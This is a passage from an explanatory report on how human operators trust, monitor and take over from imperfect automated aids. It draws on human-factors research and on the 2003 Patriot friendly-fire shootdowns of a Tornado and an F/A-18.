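| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The aid classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 tracks correctly, or 95%. But only 95 of its 590 warnings are right, or about 16%. When it gives no warning, it is right 99.95% of the time.

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation, gives the standard names for these quantities. The hit rate is the share of real threats that the aid flags, here 95%. The positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are right, here 16%, and the negative predictive value is the share of silences that are right. A manufacturer can measure the hit rate on a test range. The operator needs the predictive values, and these also depend on the base rate, the share of all tracks that are hostile. If *p* is the base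 rate, *H* the hit rate and *F* the share of friendly tracks that the aid flags, then

positive predictive value = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

With *p* = 0.01, *H* = 0.95 and *F* = 0.05, this comes to 0.0095 / 0.059, or 0.16. The same aid would be right in 68% of its warnings if 1,000 of the 10,000 tracks were hostile, and in 95% if 5,000 were.

Most people find predictive value hard to work out. In a 1998 study that Schuler describes, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians problems of the same form, about diseases and test results. The physicians found the right predictive value in 10% of cases when they received the information as probabilities, and in 46% when they received it as counts of patients.

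Overall accuracy can even point the wrong way. An aid that never warned about anything would be right about 99% of these tracks. Changing the threshold on the original aid might have effects like these (the numbers are again invented):

| Threshold | Hostile tracks missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 99 | 45% | 98.8% |
| Medium | 5 | 495 | 16% | 95.0% |
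| Low | 1 | 1,683 | 6% | 83.2% |

The high threshold gives the best accuracy and the most believable warnings, but it misses 20 attackers instead of five. Whether it is the better choice depends on what an attacker can do and whether the crew have time to examine the extra warnings that a lower threshold would produce.

### The same aid over a watch

An operator who uses the medium-threshold aid during a watch with 200 tracks will get an average of about 12 warnings, two of them correct. There will be a miss about once in ten watches, and the operator may never find out about it.

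If each warning has the same 16% chance of being right, there is a 42% chance that the first five are all false and a 17% chance that the first ten are. Since failures lower trust more than successes raise it, the operator's trust in the warnings will probably fall well before the first real attacker appears. Meanwhile, almost nothing will lower their trust in the aid's silence.

An operator is right not to treat a warning from this aid as proof that a track is hostile. But a warning raises the chance that a track is hostile from 1 in 100 to 16 in 100, and an operator who checked every flagged track would find 95 of the 100 hostile tracks by examining 590 tracks instead of 10,000. It would be a mistake to respond to warnings only as often as they turn out to be right. Schuler calls this habit probability matching, and researchers have seen it in several kinds of task. An operator who responded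 to a random 16% of the warnings would catch about 15 hostile tracks and ignore about 80 that the aid had correctly flagged.

### What operators do with warnings and with silence

Experiments broadly confirm that people respond to the predictive values. Schuler pooled 22 studies in which people used an imperfect warning aid while also doing another task. When the share of warnings that were correct rose by 10 percentage points, people followed about 7 more warnings in every 100 without checking them. When the share of silences that were correct rose by the same amount, people relied on about 9 more silences in every 100 without checking. They also checked less as either share rose. People were more likely to check a warning than to follow it unchecked when fewer than about 70% of warnings were correct. For silences, the threshold was about 60%.

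The crossing points are rough because the data on checking come from three articles for when the aid gives a warning and two for when it is silent. The averages also don't show that some people changed their approach partway through an experiment.

An operator whose warnings are right 16% of the time will probably want to check them, but may not be able to. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues (2014) ran four experiments with a simulated chemical plant, in which between 10% and 90% of the alarms were right. When participants had no way to verify an alarm and few alarms were genuine, they ignored a large share of them, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. When participants could look at the underlying data, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. When their other task became more demanding, they again ignored more alarms. An air defence crew may therefore check the same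 aid's warnings carefully on a quiet night but neglect them during a raid, when more of them are likely to be true.

The evidence for Meyer's clean division between false alarms and misses is mixed. Dixon and Wickens (2006) had people fly ten simulated missions while watching gauges for system failures, with no aid, a perfect aid, or an aid that was right 67% of the time and made only one kind of error. False alarms mostly hurt performance on the gauges, while misses mostly hurt the other tasks, as one would expect if people had to keep checking the gauges themselves. A year later, Dixon and colleagues repeated the comparison with aids that were right 60% of the time. Misses again changed only what people did when the aid was silent, but false alarms changed how they responded to both silence and alarms. People with the false-alarm-prone aid also did worse on a concurrent tracking task than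 people with no aid.

One explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. A person who responds to a false alarm usually discovers the error at once and may conclude that the whole system is poor.

That would make false alarms the worse error, but the results of other experiments conflict with this. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots with a traffic-conflict alert did better when it produced four false alarms for every miss than when it made the two errors equally often. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, found a marginal trend in the same direction among air traffic controllers, who did slightly worse with a miss-prone aid. In a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey, people complied with alarms without checking them about a quarter less often when the share of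 correct alarms fell from 90% to 70%. A smaller fall in the share of correct silences, from 98% to 93%, had an equally large effect on their willingness to rely on silence.

The disagreement probably reflects differences between the tasks. A pilot can dismiss a false traffic alert with a glance at a display, but a false alarm is much more disruptive for someone who must leave an urgent task to investigate it. Applying a general ranking of the two errors to a missile crew would be unwise, because the crew may not be able to check a distant track at all.

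Laboratory base rates are another reason for caution. Real threats are usually rare, but experimenters make them common so that a session yields enough to analyse. Schuler's worked example has a signal in 40 of 100 cases. When signals are this common, even a mediocre aid can produce fairly believable warnings, so experiments may understate how many false alarms a good aid will produce on an ordinary watch.

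### Can a bad aid be worse than none?

Operators with a poor aid do worse than they would without it, even though they could in principle ignore it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) collected 35 results from 20 studies and compared people using a diagnostic aid with people working by hand. The benefit of the aid shrank as its reliability fell, and it disappeared at about 70%. Below that, people did worse with the aid than without it.

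People seem to keep depending on bad aids even when they would do better to ignore them. Wickens and Colcombe note that this may happen with aids that are right less than about 75% of the time. Wickens and Dixon found that operators protected their performance on their other task, which may explain the dependence. An overloaded person may accept worse target detection because even a bad aid frees some attention for flying.

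The 70% figure is the point where a line through scattered results crosses zero, though designers often quote it as a minimum standard. Reliability explained less than half (41%) of the variation in those results. The threshold should also vary with the operator and the situation, as it does in the reliance rule.

The figure also refers to overall reliability, which is a poor guide to whether a warning is correct when threats are rare. The aid in the example is 95% reliable, well above the standard, but five out of six of its warnings are false.

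### Aids that inform and aids that recommend

The harm from an error also depends on which stage of the task the aid performs. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested this in *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (2007). Eighteen participants played a targeting officer who had to match enemy units with friendly units that could attack them. One form of support organised the relevant information and left the choice to the participant. Three others gave varying amounts of guidance about which pairing to choose. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

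When the aid was right, participants decided faster than they did by hand. When an aid that was 80% reliable was wrong, accuracy fell more under the three forms of decision support than under the support that only organised information. When the aid was 60% reliable, its errors hurt performance under both kinds of support.

So errors by the more reliable decision aids misled participants in a way that the information aid's errors did not. This is probably because participants who received a recommendation from a usually reliable source looked less at the data that would have shown them it was wrong. An aid that organises information leaves the person to finish the reasoning, and they may notice inconsistencies as they do so. The researchers advise designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations to give users information support, or tools for inspecting the raw data.

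This is directly relevant to targeting software, where a ranked list and a recommended strike may come from the same analysis. The study was small, though, and 80% reliability is low for equipment an army would field, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### "Friend" and "unknown"

Combat identification aids show why operators need to know how reliable each type of answer is. A soldier points a rifle-mounted device at a person and sends an electronic query. If the person carries a working transponder, the device reports "friend". If it receives no reply, it reports "unknown", and the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a comrade whose transponder has failed.

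Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, had 24 people do a simulated combat identification task without an aid and with each of two aids that differed in reliability. Both aids were always right when they responded "friend", but when they responded "unknown", the target was an enemy 67% of the time with one aid and 80% with the other. The researchers told half of the participants these percentages and left the others to learn from experience.

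The study measured reliance by how ready participants were to shoot, because someone who relies on the aid should be readier to treat an "unknown" as an enemy when the aid is more reliable. Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their readiness to it more appropriately than those who did not. Trust in the aid's answers correlated with reliance on them. Beliefs about the aid's reliability correlated with trust but not directly with reliance, which fits Lee and See's account of trust as the link between belief and behaviour.

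With the 67% aid, a soldier who took every "unknown" for an enemy and fired would be shooting at someone other than an enemy a third of the time. That share would change in a sector with more civilians or more broken transponders, because the base rates would be different.

Few studies have tested such an aid outside a simulator. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers fired live rounds from rifles fitted with an identification system that worked 100% or 60% of the time. They wore goggles that dimmed their view to different degrees. Both the dimming and the aid's reliability significantly affected the results. Twelve people are too few for a dependable estimate of how many friendly-fire incidents a better aid would prevent.

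### After a visible error

People often start with high expectations of an aid and drop them when they see it fail. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) examined this in three studies of students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, as did an automated aid.

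At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After watching it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. Students given this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

The result suggests that experience alone may not correct trust. Users can lose confidence in an aid that makes fewer mistakes than they do, because they see each of its mistakes as a failure of something that ought to work and may forgive their own. An explanation restored people's trust in the aid overall but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

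Some errors also damage trust more than others. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that an aid lost more trust by failing on cases that people found easy than by failing on hard ones. An aid that misses a soldier in plain view on a slide looks incompetent, even if it finds hidden soldiers better than any person could.

### Do pilots respond to modern AI aids in the same way?

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested similar effects in a setting closer to current military plans. Fourteen military pilots, with about 1,600 flight hours on average, and 14 people with almost no flying experience each sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. A tablet in the cockpit combined the uncrewed aircraft's sensor readings into a score from 0 to 100% for each of five tracks. Participants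 were supposed to treat a track that scored above 80% as a real target and not a decoy. They could check the score against each aircraft's readings, and after each decision they learned whether they had been right.

The experimenters controlled whether the scores were accurate. In one mission all five were right, and in another all five were wrong. In a third the first three were right and the last two wrong, and in a fourth the first three were wrong and the last two right. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.82 in the two missions that began with accurate scores and 2.37 in the two that began with inaccurate ones. Participants followed more of the recommendations and identified more tracks correctly in the missions that began with accurate scores. So they noticed that the misleading aid was bad and trusted it less, but it still made them less accurate.

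Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy at the start of a mission anchored trust, because trust did not change significantly when accuracy changed later. This is plausible, but the design does not isolate the order of the errors. The mission that began badly also had one fewer correct score than the mission that began well, and it added the task of avoiding hostile boats. Both researchers work for CAE USA, a military training and simulation company that funded the study. The recommendations came from a schedule controlled by an experimenter rather than from a working AI system, so the study tests how people respond to an AI-style display more than how they cope with the errors real systems make.

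Trust also did not consistently predict behaviour. The trust ratings that participants entered during the missions were not significantly related to how many recommendations they followed, but their answers to a questionnaire after each mission were, with a correlation of 0.48. Lehman (2019), in *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, found a clearer gap between trust and behaviour in a simulated military surveillance task. People trusted the more reliable aid more, but they did not hand the task over to it more often or sooner. Many kept control even when this meant running out of time.

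Research on AI advice outside the military has the same problem. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and argue that neither trust ratings nor rates of agreement with the AI show whether people rely on the right advice. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will score well, even if they cannot recognise any of its errors. A better test counts separately how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so they provide little evidence about trained operators.

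### When reliability shifts

All the predictive values so far assume that the aid's performance stays constant. People are slow to notice when it changes. In experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), participants classified vessels in a maritime simulation with an aid whose reliability either stayed at 75% or moved between 55% and 95%. Their use of the aid rose a little when a poor aid improved and fell by more when a good one got worse. In a follow-up the next year, with aids that were right 60% or 90% of the time, people used the aid too little at first and were slow to adjust.

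Those participants had many trials to learn from, but an operator on watch may have far fewer. Suppose that haze reduces the example aid's hit rate from 95% to 70% and doubles the share of friendly tracks it flags, from 5% to 10%. Over 10,000 tracks, the misses rise sixfold, from 5 to 30. In a watch of 200 tracks, the operator sees about 21 warnings instead of 12 and might attribute the increase to a busy sky. The tracks the aid doesn't flag are still friendly 99.7% of the time, so the operator has almost no chance of noticing the increase in misses from experience, even though it is the more dangerous change.

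The accuracy of machine-learning aids is especially prone to shift when conditions change. Engineers show such a system many labelled examples of, say, missile launchers, and a training procedure adjusts its internal values until its answers match the labels. No one writes down the criteria it uses. Its measured accuracy therefore describes its performance on material like the examples. A different season, sensor, camera angle or type of camouflage can change that accuracy, and there may be no clear point where the change begins.

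In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force experiment with a target recognition program, according to a report by Patrick Tucker in *Defense One*. Developers had trained the program to find a single missile seen at an angle. When they tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, while its own confidence was 90%. The display would not have warned an operator who had learned to trust the program on the first kind of image that the second kind was different.

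With an older rule-based system, a crew can learn the rules, such as the speed and angle of descent that mark a missile, and work out which aircraft might fool it. Crews will find it difficult to form such beliefs about process when nobody can state the system's criteria. *Trusted Partners*, from CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, identifies the growing complexity of machine-learning systems, their particular vulnerabilities and their ability to go on learning as new obstacles to appropriate trust. An update that raises average accuracy may also introduce errors on cases that the old version got right, and operators who had learned the old version's weak spots will then look for errors in the wrong places.

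An AI system's errors are harder to spot than a pump's. A faulty pump gives the wrong flow, and eventually the vat runs dry. A classifier given an object unlike anything in its training still returns one of its usual labels, in the same typeface and with the same kind of score as a correct one. Many of its mistakes also involve objects that resemble the target, such as a fuel truck that looks like a launcher from above. A system that writes summaries can produce a wrong sentence as fluent as the true ones around it.

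Machine-learning systems also make mistakes that no person would make, and operators probably lose trust in the systems when they see them, as Dzindolet's students did. Plausible errors have the opposite effect. They pass for successes unless someone checks the source material, so operators will tend to overestimate how often the aid has been right.

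## Can a supervisor tell when a trusted aid is wrong?

To catch a plausible error, an operator must check the aid's answer against the evidence behind it and know enough to see that they conflict. Supervision makes both harder. Hawley and colleagues group the problems of supervision under loss of situation awareness and decay of skill. Operators also pay less attention when little happens, and those who trust the aid have a reason to stop checking the evidence.

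### Watching for something that rarely happens

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial process control, set out much of this problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, the ability to pay attention for a long time. According to these studies, even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour if very little happens.

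An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, which happens even more rarely. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A better aid makes fewer errors for the operator to find. With the example aid in the previous section, an operator who searched the unflagged tracks for missed attackers would find none in about nine watches out of ten, however carefully they looked.

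The half-hour limit comes from very monotonous tasks, and results from everyday automation are less uniform. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that earlier studies of partly automated cars disagreed on how automation affects drivers' attention or workload. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on.

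### Complacency

Operators can also neglect an aid because they are busy. Researchers call it complacency when people monitor automation too little because they assume it is working.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

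After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently with either kind of routine.

The second result makes boredom an unlikely explanation, since monitoring alone should have been more boring. People seem to have moved their attention to the tasks that would go wrong without them. That is sensible up to a point, because someone with three tasks should look least often at the one that needs them least. But the constant condition included a routine with low reliability, so people may neglect even an unreliable aid if it behaves the same way for long enough. The variable routine kept giving people reasons to check it.

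The experiment does not refute Bainbridge's point about vigilance, because its sessions lasted only half an hour and malfunctions probably came much more often than on a real watch. The two problems also arise at different times. An air defence crew may miss an error in the fourth hour of a quiet night because little has happened to hold its attention, or during a raid because it has too much else to do.

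*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains both complacency and automation bias as effects of how people divide their attention. Both occur when people have several tasks at once, and both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not eliminate them. Muir and Moray's finding that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more fits this explanation.

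Checking everything can itself hurt performance. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which overall performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

### Out of the loop

An operator who looks at the right display at the right moment may still not understand it. According to Bainbridge, this is because people controlling a process rely on a mental picture that takes time to build. The picture consists mainly of the results of earlier predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. An operator might remember, for example, that a temperature is high but already falling because of something they did ten minutes ago. In some plants, manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

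A supervisor who has to take over suddenly is unprepared and must act on minimal information. In air defence, an operator who has followed a friendly aircraft since it turned for home has a reason to doubt a "hostile" label, but one who first notices the aircraft when it reaches the top of the queue has only the label and a few numbers to go on.

People who have been supervising automation are worse at taking over when it fails, a handicap researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In *Out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris studied it using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. After the expert system failed, low situation awareness accompanied slower decisions. They thought the most likely cause of the low awareness was a shift from active to passive processing. People have to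 relate the relevant facts to one another to plan a route, but they can accept a recommended route without doing so.

Automation's effect on operators depends on which part of the work it takes over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber divided a control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people did the task with these steps split between person and computer in different ways, and the automation failed several times. Automating the last step helped most while everything worked, but people who no longer did that step recovered less well from failures. When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and higher situation awareness, though performance improved only slightly. So automation can also improve situation awareness, presumably when people use the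 attention it frees to understand what is going on.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) comes closer to military work, comparing manual control with partial and full automation in simulated weapon release. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. This division of work resembles Patriot's semi-automatic mode. Pilots in this condition responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation, and the paper concluded that pilots should keep control over weapon release because they perform better that way. However, a faster response suggests only that the pilots were more alert. They might still have released a weapon at a target that the computer had misidentified.

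Researchers also disagree about how much situation awareness matters for performance. Bakdash and colleagues have argued that measures of it correlate poorly with how well people do. In response, *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) cites Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. Situation awareness predicted performance in 89% of the studies with objective measures, and the average correlation was 0.46. That correlation is substantial for behavioural research, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in performance. An operator who understands the situation well may still choose badly or act too late.

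### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argues that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them from the system, but that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation cannot cope.

Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new setting with few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge points out that an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner again. If the output starts to swing after they take over, they will find it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their last adjustment.

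To take over, the operator also needs to know how the process behaves well enough to work out a response to something new. People acquire this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching without practice does not replace, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

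The operator needs these abilities when the automation cannot cope. By then something is probably wrong with the process, and unusual actions will be necessary. Bainbridge therefore argues that the person who takes over should be "more rather than less skilled, and less rather than more loaded" than average. But automation has left that person with less practice than a manual operator, and they must now do several urgent things at once. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

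Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes decisions better than the operator, perhaps by using more data and more exact criteria. The operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them.

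This last argument is strongest when the supervisor and the aid have the same information. A supervisor who knows something the aid does not can catch its errors without being better at its job. For example, a Patriot operator who has heard by radio that a friendly aircraft is returning with a broken transponder can spot the error if the computer classifies it as hostile. The argument also assumes that the aid makes the same kinds of errors as a person, only less often. If the two fail on different cases, a less accurate supervisor can still correct some of the aid's errors. To do so, the supervisor has to keep some basis for judgement that does not come from the aid.

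### How the losses build on each other

Each of these problems makes the others worse. Operators who rarely check a trusted aid miss some of its errors and come to trust it even more. They also know less about the situation, so when they do check, they are less likely to notice an error. And they get less practice at the task, so they learn less about what a wrong answer looks like.

Suppose an aid produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, so it is 95% reliable throughout. The operator notices an error only if they check the output and recognise the mistake. All the numbers in this example are invented.

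| | Outputs checked | Share of errors recognised when checked | Errors found | How reliable the aid seems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New operator | 1,000 | 80% | 40 | 96.0% |
| After some months | 500 | 80% | 20 | 98.0% |
| As awareness and skill decline | 400 | 50% | 10 | 99.0% |
| Eventually | 100 | 20% | 1 | 99.9% |

The aid seems better to the operator even though it has not improved. Counting only the outputs they had checked would help operators only slightly. In the last row, an operator who did this would still find just one error in 100 outputs and estimate the aid's reliability at 99%.

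Bad outcomes can break this cycle if the operator learns of them. A process operator eventually sees spoiled product, although Bainbridge notes that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Crews and analysts who rarely learn what a target was have less chance of breaking the cycle.

Skill loss also affects self-confidence, the other belief in the reliance rule. Bainbridge observes that skilled operators know they can take over if they have to. Operators who have lost the skill may rightly conclude that they would do worse than the aid, and rely on it even when they suspect a mistake. Their decision could be correct under the rule, because *h* has fallen, but the organisation has lost the independent check the operator was there to provide.

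People do not always come to trust automation too much. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

### What more automation gains and costs

If supervisors lose touch with work they no longer do, more automation should improve results while it works and worsen them when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Three of them had helped test it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. An aid counted as more automated if it did more of a given stage of the task, or if it also took on a later stage.

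The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A value of +1 means the result always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Result | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
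| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages support the predicted trade-off, but the evidence for its drawbacks is weaker than the evidence for its benefits. Five experiments found a loss of situation awareness, four found no effect and two found a gain. Some of these experiments did not measure awareness directly, and the meta-analysis inferred the loss from operators' mistakes. The ranking method also discards the size of each effect, so a designer cannot use the figures to estimate how many more errors to expect.

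The trade-off was steepest in six experiments comparing aids that only analyse information with aids that also choose an action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This agrees with the targeting experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, which was one of the six. The second correlation seems to rest on only two experiments, so it is less reliable than its size suggests. Still, choosing an action plausibly keeps people more familiar with the situation than approving one does.

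### The objection from the control room

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning argued that these predictions do not hold for complex professional work. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and two of those four gave military personnel tasks that did not fully match their expertise. The other two used air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Routine performance was better with more automation in one of the four experiments, worse in another, and no different in the other two. Three reported on situation awareness, and none found an effect.

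This shows how little anyone knew about professionals, but it is weak evidence that they are immune. Only the study of air traffic controllers measured manual performance after the automation failed, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported a test in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures with a computer system that either left the steps to the crew or automated them to one of three degrees. While they worked, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close. Situation awareness rose with automation, although it had been predicted to fall. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with the failure.

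Wickens and colleagues made five objections:

- The valve failed, but the computer system that was helping the crews did not.
- The awareness test asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators' own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.
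- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test a trade-off between routine and failure.

The objection about numbers is now somewhat weaker. The two experimenters later added data from two more scenarios, which gave them a good chance of detecting an effect, and again found none on response time or task performance. The first objection matters more here because the crews had a working assistant and a broken plant. Such an experiment cannot show how well a crew would do with a misleading assistant, such as an aid that calls a friendly aircraft hostile.

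Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open for real workplaces. Other research in complex settings also gives some support to high automation. Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, even when operations were disrupted. At the highest level of automation, performance varied least from person to person, though a middle level also brought much of the benefit.

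### What trained crews can expect

Professional training probably protects a crew against some of these losses. The nuclear crews knew their plant well and followed written procedures, so they could check what the computer was doing against both. An air defence crew can check its equipment in the same way, but it has much less to go on when judging what is in the sky, because an enemy is trying to look like something else. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts also become complacent, which is another reason not to treat experience as a safeguard.

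The time available also matters. Bainbridge thought operators could deal with a failure by hand if they had several minutes to work out what was happening. For somewhat faster failures, responses practised until they were reflexes might give them more time. When a failure leaves only seconds and gives no warning, she saw no useful role for the operator. The machine's response then has to be reliable, and if it cannot be, she argued, nobody should build a process whose failure would be unacceptable.

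By this reasoning, a crew's awareness and skill can make more difference against slow aircraft than against ballistic missiles. An analyst reviewing a list of proposed targets may have hours. Any failure to check is then more likely to come from workload, habit or orders than from the limits of human reaction time.

With AI aids, skill decay becomes a problem for judgement as well as manual control. An analyst learns to recognise a launcher by examining many images and finding out which guesses were right. If software makes the first identification, the analyst mostly practises agreeing or disagreeing with a label. Physicians have a similar concern. In June 2026, the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published an article on whether AI is eroding clinical competence.

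Bainbridge's remark about generations may apply to these aids too. The first analysts to supervise a targeting aid learned to do the job without it, so they can compare its answers with their own. An early trial with them could overstate how effective human review will be later, when reviewers have learned the job with the aid already in place.

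## What did Patriot and Aegis show about trust in combat?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after the batteries' computers reported incoming missiles. In 1988, a US Navy cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner that its computer was tracking correctly. The cruiser used Aegis, a shipboard system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles much as Patriot does on land. Investigators reconstructed these events in detail, but nobody measured the crews' trust, so it has to be inferred from what the crews did, what their services had taught them and what they said afterwards.

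### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun its descent towards a base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew in the area was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions, and showed it coming straight at the crew. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator.

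Several things had gone wrong before that minute began. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault its crew did not know about, most likely a loss of power. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for one of the identification modes coalition aircraft used.

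The crew checked the computer's label before they fired, but the check was weaker than it looked. The computer had already counted the Tornado's lack of a transponder reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so a crew who treated the label and the missing reply as separate warnings would have counted the same fact twice.

Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer was likely to reclassify it as its flight path changed, but it would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

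### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The computer could still classify tracks and choose targets, but it could not fire a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes commanders wanted a "second look" before the system fired.

This arrangement failed on 2 April. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who was in charge of the air battle at battalion level, told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the computer could fire without further permission once the launchers left standby. When the order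 took them out of standby, the first available launcher engaged the track.

The missile was a PAC-3, a newer type that carries its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile, and the PAC-3 hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Other accounts describe the mistake differently. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command's summary said that two batteries had misidentified the aircraft itself as an Iraqi missile, and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The summary did not specify the procedures or explain the misidentification. The difference matters for judging the crew, because if the track came from interference, studying it more closely would not have shown them that an aircraft was there.

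An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight bias. A Central Command spokeswoman later said that no disciplinary action was warranted (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

Excessive trust only partly explains this accident. Commanders had put the launchers on standby because they had come to doubt the automatic mode. The tactical director either did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in, so could not predict what the order would do.

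### Two firings out of eleven

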